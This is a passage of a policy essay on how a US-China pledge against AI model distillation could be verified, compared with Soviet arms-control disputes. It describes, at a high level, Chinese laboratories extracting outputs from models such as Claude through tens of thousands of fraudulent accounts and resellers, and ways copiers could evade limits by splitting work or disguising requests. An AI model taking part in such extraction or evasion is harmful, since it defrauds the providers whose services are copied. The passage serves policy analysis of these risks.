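The United States would also have to reveal something, since evidence good enough for a prosecution would probably show how American companies recognise false accounts. Some of that evidence might reach the people who run those accounts.

### Where the Soviet comparison breaks down

The ABM Treaty had an explicit rule about radars, but no agreement between the United States and China specifies what distillation a company may do. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and the 2015 pledge on hacking bound only governments. Just Security calls it a novel legal question whether model outputs count as trade secrets. Anthropic sends its models' outputs to anyone who pays, so they are not secret in the usual sense.

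The SS-19 missile is a closer precedent in this respect than the radar, because it exceeded a limit that only the Americans had declared. The United States likewise defined illicit distillation on its own, as covert and industrial in scale. China never accepted that definition, so conduct that fits it may be objectionable but does not show that China breaks its commitments.

The parties also differ, since the Soviet government both signed the treaty and built the radar, while the Chinese government did not open the false accounts. It has great power over its technology companies, but being able to stop something does not prove that it approved. Even in the Soviet case, where the state employed everyone involved, it took a Central Committee adviser's private note to cast doubt on the claim that the military had misled the leadership. Comparable Chinese papers, if they exist, are not available.

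The Soviets could also show that they had corrected the breach by tearing down the radar, which satellites could confirm. A laboratory can delete its file of copied answers, but the model keeps what it learned from them, and if the model is open, people everywhere have already downloaded it. The company can only offer to stop copying. An American provider could check this only by watching whether the suspicious requests stopped, and they would also appear to stop if the company had disguised them better.

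Just Security proposes an aggregate finding that has several of these difficulties. It links distillation to stockpiling, smuggled chips, front companies and computing rented abroad, and concludes that the problem is "a persistent pattern of adaptation and circumvention". The description is fair, but it combines different kinds of conduct. Smuggling chips breaks American export law, while renting them abroad often used a gap that the Commerce Department closed only in November. The advisory committee of 1983 mixed circumventions with breaches in a similar way. The chip rules are also American laws that China opposed from the start. Evading them shows how badly Chinese companies want chips, but it is poor evidence of whether the Chinese government would keep a promise it had chosen to make. The mixed record of the 2015 pledge is a better guide to that.

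### Whose theft a pledge would cover

A no-theft pledge would supply the missing rule, but its drafters would first have to address the charge of hypocrisy. Just Security acknowledges that American developers often collected training text in ways that may have broken websites' terms of service. After Anthropic made its accusations in February, Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

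Just Security replies that the cases differ because the Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and because writers can sue American companies in American courts. It adds that the government's interest in keeping capabilities from the Chinese military doesn't depend on whether American companies behaved well. This argument works as a defence of sanctions, since a government doesn't need a clean record to protect its security, but it works less well for a pledge, which both governments have to sign. If the pledge defined theft as collecting material against the owner's terms, American companies would have been among the largest offenders. A definition based on false identities and stolen payment details would avoid most of this problem, but it would leave out copying that a company did under its own name.

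### Lists, totals and tolerances

The simplest pledge would list banned practices. Each government could promise to bar its companies from opening accounts under false identities, passing customers' requests to a foreign model without telling anyone, or obtaining a competitor's files through new employees. One proven case would then be a violation, as it was when the Soviets moved two small radars to Gomel, and nobody would have to add up minor incidents.

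Copiers can get around a list of bans by switching to whatever it omits. None of the three bans above, for example, would cover SenseTime's purchase of transcripts of other people's conversations from data vendors. But a longer list could discourage legitimate research. The Center for Data Innovation, which supports action against large-scale copying, thinks a bill in Congress on the subject needs changes to avoid this. No list can usefully ban researchers from remembering which experiments failed.

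A pledge could instead limit the total over a period, which would cover slow accumulation by any route where violations can be counted. Outsiders cannot measure that total, because the American company holds the logs and decides which accounts belong together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pledge allowed 20 million unauthorised exchanges a year and a provider found 30 million passing through a network of resellers with many customers. China would be in compliance if half of them came from Chinese developers, for a total of 15 million, but in breach if four-fifths did, for a total of 24 million. An independent auditor could examine the logs but would still have to guess who was behind each account. The count would also be a poor measure of harm, since it does not show how much the copier's model improved.

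A tolerance would excuse small amounts, as the nuclear test treaty excuses one or two slight breaches a year. It would keep governments from quarrelling over a university's 5,000 answers. A tolerance of a million exchanges a year for each developer would also have excused Xiaomi's 400,000 and the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Companies could split the work to stay within it. Twenty developers with 900,000 exchanges each would together reach 18 million, more than the total that Anthropic called industrial-scale in February. A single allowance for the whole country would prevent this, but the government would then have to divide it among its companies, and so license the conduct it had promised to stop.

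Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. According to PolicyRisk, the State Department would publish a list of those it found to have carried out or directed "extraction attacks" in the past year. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The one-year window would let a company that stops stay off future lists, but names could remain posted for up to five years, which weakens the incentive to stop.

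### Private complaints

The meetings in Chengdu already worked somewhat like the old Standing Consultative Commission. Krass argued in 1985 that a public accusation makes a government defend the culprit, and the Chinese replies fit his argument. Officials who heard the complaint in private said they were open to acting, but after the public advisory two ministries issued denials. This is only one comparison, and the account of the private talks comes from an American official.

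The two governments could discuss such complaints regularly in a forum such as their new AI dialogue or the Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The objection is that a forum could cause delay. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks that Beijing's aim at this year's summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". AI models also become outdated within months, so if a forum took as long over a case as the 1970s commission took over the launch control posts, nobody would still be using the model by the time the complaint was settled. A forum would need deadlines for replies, which the 2015 dialogue at least tried to supply by reviewing how quickly each side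 answered requests.

### Penalties that can be reversed

Just Security's plan for penalties has three phases. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and normally refuse licences to supply them. It would need only "reasonable cause to believe" that they threatened American interests, a far lower standard than the one the espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed to meet. Next, an emergency order from the president would stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and impose sanctions on the people who ran the campaigns and the resellers who supplied the accounts. If the laboratories still did not change, the government would freeze their property and cut them off from American business. At every stage it would state what the laboratories must do to have the penalties lifted, such as verifiably ending the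 campaigns and dismantling the networks of accounts.

The conditions for reversal are the best part of the plan. When Reagan abandoned the SALT limits, he left the Soviets no conditions they could still meet to reverse his decision. But "verifiably" is a demanding standard when anyone can verify only an absence of requests. Just Security acknowledges that Chinese companies have avoided earlier listings by creating new subsidiaries within weeks, and that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American industry cannot easily replace. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

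Zhipu's record suggests a problem with the first phase. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, and Anthropic still attributed millions of exchanges with Claude to it in 2026. That does not prove that listing fails as a deterrent, because Zhipu was listed for something else and could not have got off the list by leaving Claude alone. For the same reason, a company that is already listed has less to lose by copying.

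The new chip rule has this defect on a larger scale, although officials could reduce it. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies must in some cases obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the Commerce Department will consider each request separately. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, had already urged the department to consider the risk that companies conducting distillation attacks would benefit from chips they rent abroad. If the department granted permission more readily for customers with no record of using false accounts, Chinese developers would have a reason to stop using them, which they would not have if it refused every request.
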